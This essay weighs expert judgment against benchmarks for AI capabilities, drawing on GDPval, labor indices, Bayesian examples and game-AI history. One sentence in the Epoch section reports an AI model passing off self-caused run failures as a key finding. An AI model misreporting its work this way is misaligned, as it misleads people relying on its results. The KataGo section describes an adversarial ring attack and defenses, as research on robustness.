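Some open-ended projects also have an outcome that anyone can check without an expert panel. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. But the app's presence in the store is only weak evidence of its quality.

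When a test is misleading, a better measurement may reveal the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in use. That count of missed cases is stronger evidence against the tool than doctors' dislike of it would have been.

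### Who writes the hardest questions

Esposito and Zhang argue that measurement itself depends more on experts as AI improves. A question separates two models only if one of them gets it right and the other doesn't. They express a question's power to separate the best models as:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal and falls as the question becomes too easy or too hard. The last term, z, is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the question has leaked or developers have optimized for it. As c rises, old questions become too easy, and the useful information comes from a few questions near the limit of what models can do.

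Suppose two models score 97 and 94 on a 100-question test, and both get the same 90 easy questions right. The difference in their scores comes entirely from the other ten. If the answer key is wrong on three of those ten, a model that answers every question correctly will still score only 97, and a weaker model that happens to give the key's wrong answers could score higher. To find such errors, the test's designers need people who can solve the questions themselves.

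Esposito and Zhang say that few people can write such questions, because the writers need to know both their field and how AI systems fail. They cite pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work. People usually earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The premium is some evidence that such people are scarce, but not that their questions are valid. Micro1 also benefits if AI companies believe they need its experts.

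The argument supports having experts help build a measurement, but not letting them overrule a score after they have seen it. If an expert writes a question and its answer before any model attempts it, their later opinion of a model can't change its score.

### Why not build a better test?

Defenders of measurement respond to all of these complaints by saying that experts who find a test inadequate should build a better one. If lawyers say that a benchmark ignores whether an argument is persuasive, they can collect arguments, have other lawyers grade them blind and publish the results. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for this kind of work, which includes defining the ability precisely, keeping some questions secret and examining what kinds of mistakes models make.

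This is a good answer when the complaint is specific and there is time to act on it. But a hospital or law firm may have to decide about a system this month, before anyone has written the new test. A well-explained objection from its own staff may then be the best evidence it has.

Designers also disagree about how to make a better test trustworthy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing data on individual questions, because outsiders can't properly check a test's validity from its overall scores. Esposito and Zhang would instead publish the procedures and keep questions secret while they are in use, because models might train on published ones. Releasing questions after they are retired would partly address both concerns, but until then users have to trust the people who wrote the questions.

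### Whether experts agree and turn out to be right

Supporters of giving experts the final word need to show that different experts would reach the same verdict. This is hard to show for research papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a rerun would have reversed about half of the acceptances. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so they would have agreed about 62.5% of the time by chance. They actually agreed about 75% of the time, which gives a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.33.

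Disagreement also limits how accurate an expert can be. About half of the variation in the NeurIPS review scores was subjective. If half of the variation in one reviewer's scores is unrelated to the quality of the papers, the correlation between those scores and quality can't exceed √0.5, about 0.71. Averaging three independent reviewers raises the limit to about 0.87. Reviewers who share a bias will fall below that limit even if they agree closely.

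Supporters also need evidence that expert judgments have proved right. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 seven years later. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if experts who assess AI show the same pattern, their rejection of weak work deserves more trust than their ranking of strong work.

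The rejections in the shadow evaluations were of this more trustworthy kind, but nobody has shown that other specialists would agree with them. To find out, researchers could mix the papers with human work, remove the authors' names, and have several specialists each grade all of them independently. They could also ask each specialist to predict whether the next model will produce a paper that a leading conference accepts, and record how many predictions come true.

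## The case for weighing both according to the decision

A third view is that the weight given to measurements and expert judgment should depend on the decision, with neither favored by default. Its supporters ask how reliable each source is for the ability in question, and how bad it would be to get this particular decision wrong. They might give a panel of lawyers a lot of weight when a firm is choosing a drafting tool, but little when a government wants to know what next year's models will be able to do.

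### When intuition is reliable

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions. They expected to disagree about the reliability of experts, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they agreed most of the time. The paper describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. This requires an environment with cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

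Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict how it will change.

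Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them himself.

An expert's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

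Kahneman and Klein think formulas beat clinicians mainly where the cues are weak, because a formula uses even a weak cue consistently. But formulas also need certain conditions, including a reliable outcome to predict, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. AI benchmarks often fall short of the last condition, since a new model can differ greatly from the models on which researchers checked the benchmark.

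### Judging a new AI system

Whether an expert judging an AI's work meets the two conditions depends on the question. A lawyer assessing a particular contract has years of practice at the task, and most of the cues they know still apply when a machine wrote it. Judging whether the system can draft contracts in general requires predicting work that nobody has seen yet. The lawyer has learned from working with people that someone who gets a difficult clause right will rarely botch an easy one. A model may not follow that pattern, and any pattern the lawyer does find may change with a new version.

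How soon experts can judge a model's work varies by field. A programmer can run a model's code and find out within seconds whether it works, though not whether colleagues will be able to maintain it in two years. A financial planner may wait decades to learn whether a model's advice was good. Experts can also cause the results they expect. Someone who thinks a model is useless may give it a one-line request, get a poor answer and take that as confirmation.

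Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" to describe professionals being skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Judging finished work and predicting what a system can do are plausibly separate skills too. If so, the lawyer's opinion of a particular contract deserves considerable weight, but their opinion of the system's limits deserves much less unless they have used that version often and checked the results.

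It is harder to say whether a whole profession qualifies. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that important tasks in legal reasoning and intelligence analysis arguably meet the two conditions. But Kahneman and Klein cite a review in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed court judges and intelligence analysts among the professionals who performed poorly. The two accounts may concern different tasks, so it is safer to assess each task separately than to judge the profession as a whole.

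### Turning judgment into a measurement

If experts are most reliable when they judge finished work in their own field, researchers can base a measurement on those judgments. GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals, is a large example. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them the highest-earning occupations done mostly on a computer. They accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Those they accepted averaged 14 years of experience and based each task on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

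Blinding limits the effect of a system's reputation, and asking graders to choose between two pieces of work deals with differences in how strict they are. Two accountants may disagree about whether a report deserves five or seven out of ten and still agree that it is better than another report. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so one grader's quirks had limited influence. Because each attempt was compared with a professional's version of the same task, the result is easier to interpret than an average mark out of ten.

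Graders still disagreed often. Their 71% agreement is one minus the average gap between two graders' verdicts, with a win for the model counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two people picking among the three verdicts at random would score about 56%, so 71% is weaker agreement than it sounds. The graders also agreed less about the stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's.

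A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the work was slightly dull or dangerously wrong. In a follow-up check, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other professionals how bad its work was. They rated GPT-5's version as better in about 23% of their ratings, acceptable but weaker in roughly half, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. Around 3% of the ratings were catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

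### How good is good enough

The win rate that a system needs depends on how people will use it. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole job themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time needed for review, H is the professional's own time for the task, and w is the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, which gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, a modest saving. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5%, so trying it first would have added about an hour to the professional's time.

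The break-even win rate is (M + R)/H, or about 28%. A model that usually loses to professionals can therefore be worth trying if someone checks its work. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes bad work, and it leaves out the cost of any catastrophic error the reviewer misses. A win rate of 39% would be far too low for a firm that wants to send the model's work straight to clients.

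Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra.

The Remote Labor Index, a similar test, gives very different results. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best system. The projects include architecture, animation and 3D design, and the standard is whether a paying client would accept the result. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions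 and exclude work that requires specialized software or talking to other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

An animation studio should therefore pay more attention to the Remote Labor Index, and an office that mainly writes reports to GDPval. Both would learn more from testing AI on their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a test at the research group Epoch AI, which marked AI models on tasks its staff do regularly, using the standards it applies to employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

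In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch did hand over one part of a job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the two in its title, still fell short of the employee standard.

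### When the graders don't agree

Blinding and numerical scores don't guarantee a usable measurement. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models plan medical research better with a package of written procedures and analysis tools. The models had to design a study that would use genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts rated 21 anonymized plans from 1 to 7. Plans made with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, but the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by an average of 0.67 points.

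Yao and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters always give the same score and about 0 if their scores for the same plan are no more alike than their scores for different plans. It was −0.15. The experts may still have been competent, because if all 21 plans were about equally good, even small differences of opinion would outweigh the differences between plans. Either way, the ratings can't establish whether the package helped. Yao and colleagues work for the company that publishes the package, and they say the result isn't confirmatory.

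The study's two raters marked plans on a scale, with no human-written plan for comparison. With so few raters, one person's taste could also shift every average. More raters and direct comparisons between plans might have revealed a difference, if there was one.

Another remedy is to have experts agree beforehand on what they are looking for. At the company Forum AI, Goldfarb and colleagues asked senior specialists to explain their verdicts on actual AI answers, turned the explanations into written standards, and revised these until other experts could apply them consistently. Two experts then judged whether AI answers about the news were neutral, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Forum AI is promoting its own method, and experts may consistently apply the wrong standard. But when a standard is written down, critics can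 identify the part they think is wrong.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

An evaluator can combine a panel's verdict and a test result arithmetically once the error rates of both are known. For example, a company might want to know whether a new model can find serious security flaws in software. Based on experience with similar models, it puts the probability at 20% before seeing either result. The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", or 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

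The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model has the ability than if it doesn't. Say that a panel of security experts approves 60% of models that have the ability and 20% of models that lack it. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 80% of capable models and 20% of the others pass a test, a pass has a ratio of 4. Bayes' rule says to multiply:

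odds after the evidence = odds before × panel's ratio × test's ratio

If the panel approves and the model passes, the odds are 0.25 × 3 × 4 = 3, which is a probability of 75%.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among models with the same ability, the test result doesn't help predict the panel's verdict. If the experts had simply followed the test score, their approval would add nothing, and the odds would be 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become too confident when evidence is both redundant and flimsy, because the pieces fit together so well. The company can avoid this by having the experts write down their verdict before they see the score. Even then, the panel and the test could both be wrong for the same reason if they used problems from the model's training data.

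The same method works when the panel and the test disagree. With these error rates, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the panel's disapproval and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a failed test.

| Expert panel | Test | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Pass | 75% |
| Disapproves | Pass | 33% |
| Approves | Fail | 16% |
| Disapproves | Fail | 3% |

The test counts for more than the panel here only because it has lower error rates. If the panel were more accurate, or if many incapable models passed the test, the panel would count for more.

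### How sure someone needs to be

Whether 75% is enough depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Call the probability of the ability p. Acting as if the model has the ability is a mistake if it doesn't, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong yes. The expected cost of not acting is p times the cost of a wrong no. Acting is cheaper when p is greater than:

cost of a wrong yes / (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

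Suppose the company is thinking of replacing its human security reviewers with the model. If it wrongly trusts the model, flaws will reach its customers. If it wrongly distrusts the model, it only keeps paying the reviewers. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the threshold for trusting the model is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. A favorable panel and a passed test together fall short of that, so the company should keep its reviewers. To reach 90%, it would need another independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, such as approval from a second panel as good as the first.

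The model's developer has a different decision to make, which is whether to add safeguards against criminals using the same ability to break into computer systems. Unnecessary safeguards would annoy some customers, but missing safeguards could lead to serious attacks. If the second mistake is 19 times as bad as the first, the threshold for adding safeguards is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Only one of the four cases in the table falls below that, the one in which the panel disapproves and the model fails the test.

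So the same evidence can be too weak to justify relying on a model and more than strong enough to justify guarding against it. The developer should have safeguards in place before the test, because its starting estimate of 20% was already above its threshold. A failed test alone wouldn't justify removing them, since it would lower the probability only to about 6%.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

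Critics can fairly question these numbers. Justifying a ratio of 3 for a panel's approval would require a record of panels judging many AI systems whose real abilities later became clear. Such records are scarce, and they go out of date as models change. An ability is also rarely all or nothing. A model might reliably find common flaws but miss every unusual one. A formula can therefore make a guess seem better supported than it is.

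Supporters reply that people who refuse to use numbers still weigh the evidence. A manager who says "The experts liked it, but the test result worries me, so let's wait" has judged how reliable each source is and how serious a mistake would be. If the manager writes those judgments down as numbers, colleagues can see which one they disagree with.

They can also check whether the disagreement affects each decision. If the panel approves and the model passes, a starting estimate of 5% rises to about 39%, and one of 50% rises to about 92%. The developer should have safeguards in either case. The company's decision about its reviewers depends on the starting estimate, because only people who start above about 43% end up over the 90% threshold. The two sides would then know that their disagreement is about how capable such models usually are.

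This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are useless, but people can still choose numbers that suit them. A company eager to save money can lower its estimate of what undetected flaws cost after seeing the results. Its customers, who would bear much of that cost, may have no say. Setting the threshold before the results arrive makes this harder. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the company could have the model and its reviewers check the same software for a few months and count the serious flaws each missed.

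## Can experts recognize strength in an unfamiliar form? Evidence from games

Games are the easiest place to check experts' judgments of an AI system, because the rules decide who won. They also test whether experts can recognize skill that looks nothing like their own, since programs often find moves that no strong human would play. In some of the best-known matches, experts misjudged the program, but the score could also be misleading.

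### The champion who lost to a weaker player

Backgammon players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls, and either player can offer to double the stakes during a game. On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, a program named BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, its programmer, Berliner (1980), recalls that spectators came to laugh, expecting a mediocre effort. The program appeared inside a robot that rolled around and bumped into things, which probably added to that impression. But the program played steadily, and only the very best players could spot most of its mistakes.

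Some people had taken the program more seriously. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had contributed some of its backgammon knowledge, gave it a 35% to 40% chance of winning, according to *Backgammon AI*, Berliner's article for general readers. The bookmakers rated its chances about the same, offering 3 to 2 on the machine and 1 to 2 on Villa. Those odds imply chances of 40% and 67%, and scaling them to total 100%, which removes the bookmakers' margin, gives the program 37.5%.

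Berliner then reviewed the games and concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player." The program had made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to plainly bad, while Villa had made no serious errors. Berliner also had the program choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa had a real choice. It picked Villa's move 51 times. Of its 29 other choices, one was clearly better than Villa's and seven were clearly worse. Berliner didn't consider himself a strong enough player to judge the remaining 21. The program had also rolled somewhat better dice.

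This verdict is credible partly because Berliner had good reason to prefer the opposite one. The program's win was also weak evidence that it was Villa's equal. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win about a third of 7-point matches against a world-class opponent. A player as good as Villa would win half, so the program was only 1.5 times as likely to win if it was Villa's equal than if it was a good intermediate player. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that it was his equal should have raised that to about 14% after the match.

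Berliner still thought contests were a better test of AI than expert testimony, which he called "clearly less desirable." He wanted a longer series of games. From only five games, an expert who studied the moves could learn more about the program than someone who knew only the score.

### Backgammon experts change their minds

TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned mainly by playing against itself. A neural network estimated each side's chances in a position. After every move, a learning rule adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one. At the end of the game, the rule used the actual result in place of a new estimate. Tesauro built in some features that human experts consider important, but nobody told the program which moves were good.

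In Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the results against leading players improve from version to version:

| Version | Games | Program's net result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

The last row comes from a session with Bill Robertie, another former world champion, who trailed until the final game. Robertie judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. He thought it would be the favorite in a long session because it never got tired or careless.

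Forty games were too few to support an estimate as precise as Robertie's. The stakes can double several times in a game, so results vary a lot. If the standard deviation of one game's result is 3 points, the standard error of the average over n games is 3/√n, which is about 0.47 points for 40 games. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take 3,600 games. Robertie must have relied a good deal on his judgment of the program's moves.

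Players could check individual moves better with a computer rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. With 10,000 trials and the same standard deviation, the standard error falls to 0.03. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, analyzed dozens of TD-Gammon's games, using rollouts for all the difficult decisions. He concluded that TD-Gammon's judgment of positions was "far better than mine", though he could still outplay it in some technical endings.

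Rollouts also overturned some of the experts' beliefs. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed to try to build a strong point there soon. In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollouts, which favored the safer play of splitting the two rearmost pieces. A few top players tried the split in tournaments and did well. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

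The experts had practiced for decades, but the luck of the dice made it hard to learn from their results. Kahneman and Klein say reliable intuition requires clear feedback. A slightly inferior opening wins nearly as often as a good one, so a player could slot for years without noticing that it was the weaker play. Rollouts provided clearer feedback than ordinary play had.

One objection is that TD-Gammon itself played the rollouts used to check its judgments. A program that misjudges a type of position may misplay it in every trial, and the average will then contain the same error. Tesauro answered that even rollouts by intermediate programs had proved trustworthy for most normal positions. Newer rollouts partly support the objection. They still favor splitting with 4-1 and 5-1, but for 2-1 they put slotting slightly ahead again, and some players have gone back to it.

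In a 1998 exhibition, the score and the rollouts favored different players. A later version of TD-Gammon lost to Malcolm Davis, a leading player, by 8 points over 100 games. By rollout estimates, the program moved its pieces better, losing 0.050 points per game through errors in moving them, compared with 0.183 for Davis. But it also lost 32 points on a single bad decision to double, a kind of error that a real opponent can exploit.

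### What Kasparov saw in Deep Blue

The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and won the first game of their 1997 rematch. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue made a puzzling rook move that lost at once. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, says the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game when a bug made it play a random one instead. That night a colleague fixed the bug, which had already made the program give away a pawn in a training game.

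Kasparov's team reportedly stayed up looking for the logic behind the move, and Kasparov is said to have attributed it to superior intelligence. The experts mistook a programming error for deep play because they assumed an odd move had a reason behind it, which is a sensible assumption against strong human players.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a queen invasion that seemed to win a pawn and instead played a quiet bishop move that closed off Kasparov's counterplay. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write in *A new era* that Kasparov's camp found it eerie to watch a machine play so patiently. In the first game it had gone after material, as they expected of a computer. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called the bishop move "incredibly refined", and Kasparov suspected that a human grandmaster had supplied it, according to ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*.

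Deep Blue's log suggests it played the move that looked like human restraint because it had calculated further than the humans had. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, by the computer scientist Hyatt, reproduces the log. Deep Blue favored the queen move until its search reached a depth of eleven levels, where the move's score fell from 55 to 32. The bishop move scored 37, so Deep Blue played it. Hyatt's own chess program, running on ordinary hardware, also dropped the queen move within seconds. By his analysis, the invasion would not have won a pawn.

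The Independent reported that Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Campbell thinks he overestimated the machine and assumed it would never have allowed a draw. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, gave Foo a similar account, but said Kasparov denied that the random move in game one had affected him. The popular story that Kasparov lost the match because of a bug is therefore a guess. There is better evidence that he overestimated the machine in game two, because his own aide said so.

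Deep Blue won the match with two wins, one loss and three draws. That doesn't show it was the stronger player, because when two equal players play three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two. ChessBase's *Komodo 8*, which reviews the games using a much stronger modern program, rates Kasparov's play as better overall. Experts who concluded from the match that computers had overtaken people at chess were relying on very little evidence, although computers did overtake people soon afterward.

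### Professionals underestimate AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Many professionals thought computers were a decade or more from matching them. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a secret match. Fan said in *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016) that he "never imagined" he could lose. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, told Scientific American that he too had expected Fan to win.

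DeepMind published the Fan games in January 2016 and announced a March match against Lee Sedol, the most successful player of the previous decade. Professionals could now study AlphaGo's play, and most of those who made predictions chose Lee. Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* (2016) reports that Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, also expected Lee to win. Experts who reviewed the games thought that AlphaGo sometimes failed to consider the whole board. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Hajin Lee, a professional and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave AlphaGo and Lee Sedol equal chances.

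AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee's forecast had the right score for the wrong player.

The professionals may still have judged the games they had seen correctly. Fan was ranked 633rd in the world, so beating him did not make AlphaGo a favorite against Lee, and the program had five more months to improve before playing Lee. DeepMind later gave the version that played Lee an Elo rating of 3,739 and the version that played Fan 3,144. That 595-point gap means the newer version should score about 97% against the older one. Ratings from games between related programs can exaggerate such gaps, but the experts were using an old program's games to predict how a new one would do. Lee knew that AI was advancing quickly and had said that the outcome would be hard to guess in a year or two, but it happened sooner than he expected.

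### Moves that looked like mistakes

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although convention favored the third or fourth. The professional Michael Redmond, a commentator, called it a very strange move, and his co-host thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui was puzzled at first, but came to think it beautiful. The chance of a human playing it was about one in 10,000, according to AlphaGo's model of human play. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes several moves in that game as creative and surprising to the expert commentators.

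AlphaGo's win made the move famous and showed that it wasn't a blunder serious enough to lose the game to a top professional, but a win doesn't prove that every move was good. Commentators who waited to see how the move affected the rest of the board judged it more accurately than those who compared it with what a human would play.

Other moves looked slack, especially late in a game when AlphaGo was ahead. It gave up territory that a professional would have taken, and its lead shrank. It did this because it chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, and in Go a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50.

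Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 80% of the time and a 10-point loss otherwise. A quieter move leads to a 2-point win 95% of the time and a 10-point loss otherwise. The average margins are:

0.80 × 20 − 0.20 × 10 = 14 points

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 points

A player who counts territory sees the quiet move as giving up more than 12 points. But it cuts the chance of losing from 20% to 5%, so AlphaGo would play it. People have good reason to care about the margin, because they can't estimate a 95% chance of winning precisely and a large lead protects them against later mistakes. A program that estimates its chances more accurately has less need for a large lead.

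This may also have misled the experts who studied the Fan games. If a program is designed only to win, a narrow victory over a weaker player doesn't mean the weaker player came close to winning. The size of the lead, a familiar sign of strength among humans, was much less informative here.

### How much a short match can show

If two players are equally strong and there are no draws, each game is like a coin toss. One of them wins at least four games out of five with probability:

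(5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 6/32 = 18.75%

The 5 is the number of ways to win exactly four games, and the 1 is the single way to win all five. So if AlphaGo had been no better than Lee, it would still have won at least four games almost one time in five. Its 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.8/0.2), or about 241 Elo points, but five games are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 28% to more than 99%, which is equivalent to a range from about 160 Elo points behind Lee to more than 900 ahead.

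A far more informative result came around the new year of 2017, when an improved AlphaGo played top professionals online under the name Master and won all 60 of its completed games.

| Match | Wins and losses | Chance that an equal player does at least as well | 95% range for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1, leaving out draws | 50% | 9% to 99% |
| AlphaGo against Fan, 2015 | 5–0 | 3.1% | 48% to 100% |
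| AlphaGo against Lee, 2016 | 4–1 | 18.75% | 28% to 99% |
| Master against professionals online | 60–0 | less than one in 10¹⁷ | 94% to 100% |

A win rate of 94%, the bottom of the range for Master, corresponds to a lead of about 480 Elo points. The run leaves no serious doubt that the program was stronger than its opponents in those games. But most of the games were very fast, which favors a computer, and the professionals were facing its style for the first time.

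These figures assume that the games are independent and that neither side's strength changes during the match. Lee may well have learned something about AlphaGo as he played. He won the fourth game after an unexpected move in the center. AlphaGo replied badly and kept estimating that it was winning for several more moves. Programs as strong as AlphaGo turned out to have a weakness that an opponent could exploit repeatedly, although in a 4–1 match the loss could look like a single lapse.

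### How amateurs can beat a superhuman program

KataGo is a freely available Go program that, judged by its results in ordinary games, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo and was rewarded for winning. After training, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

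Their attacker plays Go poorly in general, and human amateurs beat it easily. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human would see the danger, but KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring, apparently because its network misjudges groups with this circular shape. More search helps KataGo, but the attack could still win when KataGo used up to ten million search steps ("visits") per move.

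People can carry out the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help. A player equal to KataGo would win at least 14 of 15 games about once in 2,000 tries. Pelrine also beat several other superhuman programs the same way, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

Neither professional opinion nor KataGo's record had revealed the problem. Good players rarely build these rings against each other, so even a very large number of ordinary games contained little sign of it. But once the researchers had a game that KataGo had lost, a Go player could use their expertise to see what KataGo had missed, describe it in a sentence and learn to exploit it.

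KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense and two others. One was to repeatedly train a new attacker and then retrain KataGo against it, and the other was to use a different type of neural network. The defenses stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

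The developer added more positions in February 2024. The researchers then retrained an earlier attacker, which learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits per move. That is well below the original success rate, and the researchers suggest that the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Still, KataGo lost most of these games, even though professionals can't beat it by normal play. Later versions may resist better, but testing this would require training a new attacker against the current version, since the failure of old attacks wouldn't rule out new ones.

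### A win rate depends on the opponents

No set of Elo ratings can reproduce KataGo's results, because they form a circle. By the Elo formula, an attacking program that beats KataGo 97% of the time should rank about 600 points above it. KataGo ranks above every professional, and professionals rank above amateurs, yet amateurs beat the attacking program. Elo ratings work as long as the opponents play roughly the same kind of game.

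A win rate is always an average over a particular set of opponents. Say that KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who know the attack. If a is the share of opponents who know it, the overall win rate is:

0.99(1 − a) + 0.03a

KataGo wins 98.9% of its games when one opponent in a thousand knows the attack, and nobody looking at that total would suspect a fault. The same program wins only 51% when half of its opponents know the attack.

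Playing more games against the usual opponents would make the 98.9% estimate more precise but would not correct this. Someone who wants a training partner can reasonably rely on that figure because they have no reason to use the attack, but the organizer of an online tournament with prize money can't, since one player who learns the attack could use it in every round and teach it to the others.

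## Do developers' impressions or automated tests track useful work? Evidence from software

Unlike a game, software work has no final score. Code can run correctly but be hard to maintain, and developers can enjoy a tool that wastes their time. People have mostly judged how useful AI is for programming by what developers say about it and how models score on automated tests. When researchers compared each of these with measures closer to useful work, both overstated how useful AI was.

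### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known check on developers' impressions is the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

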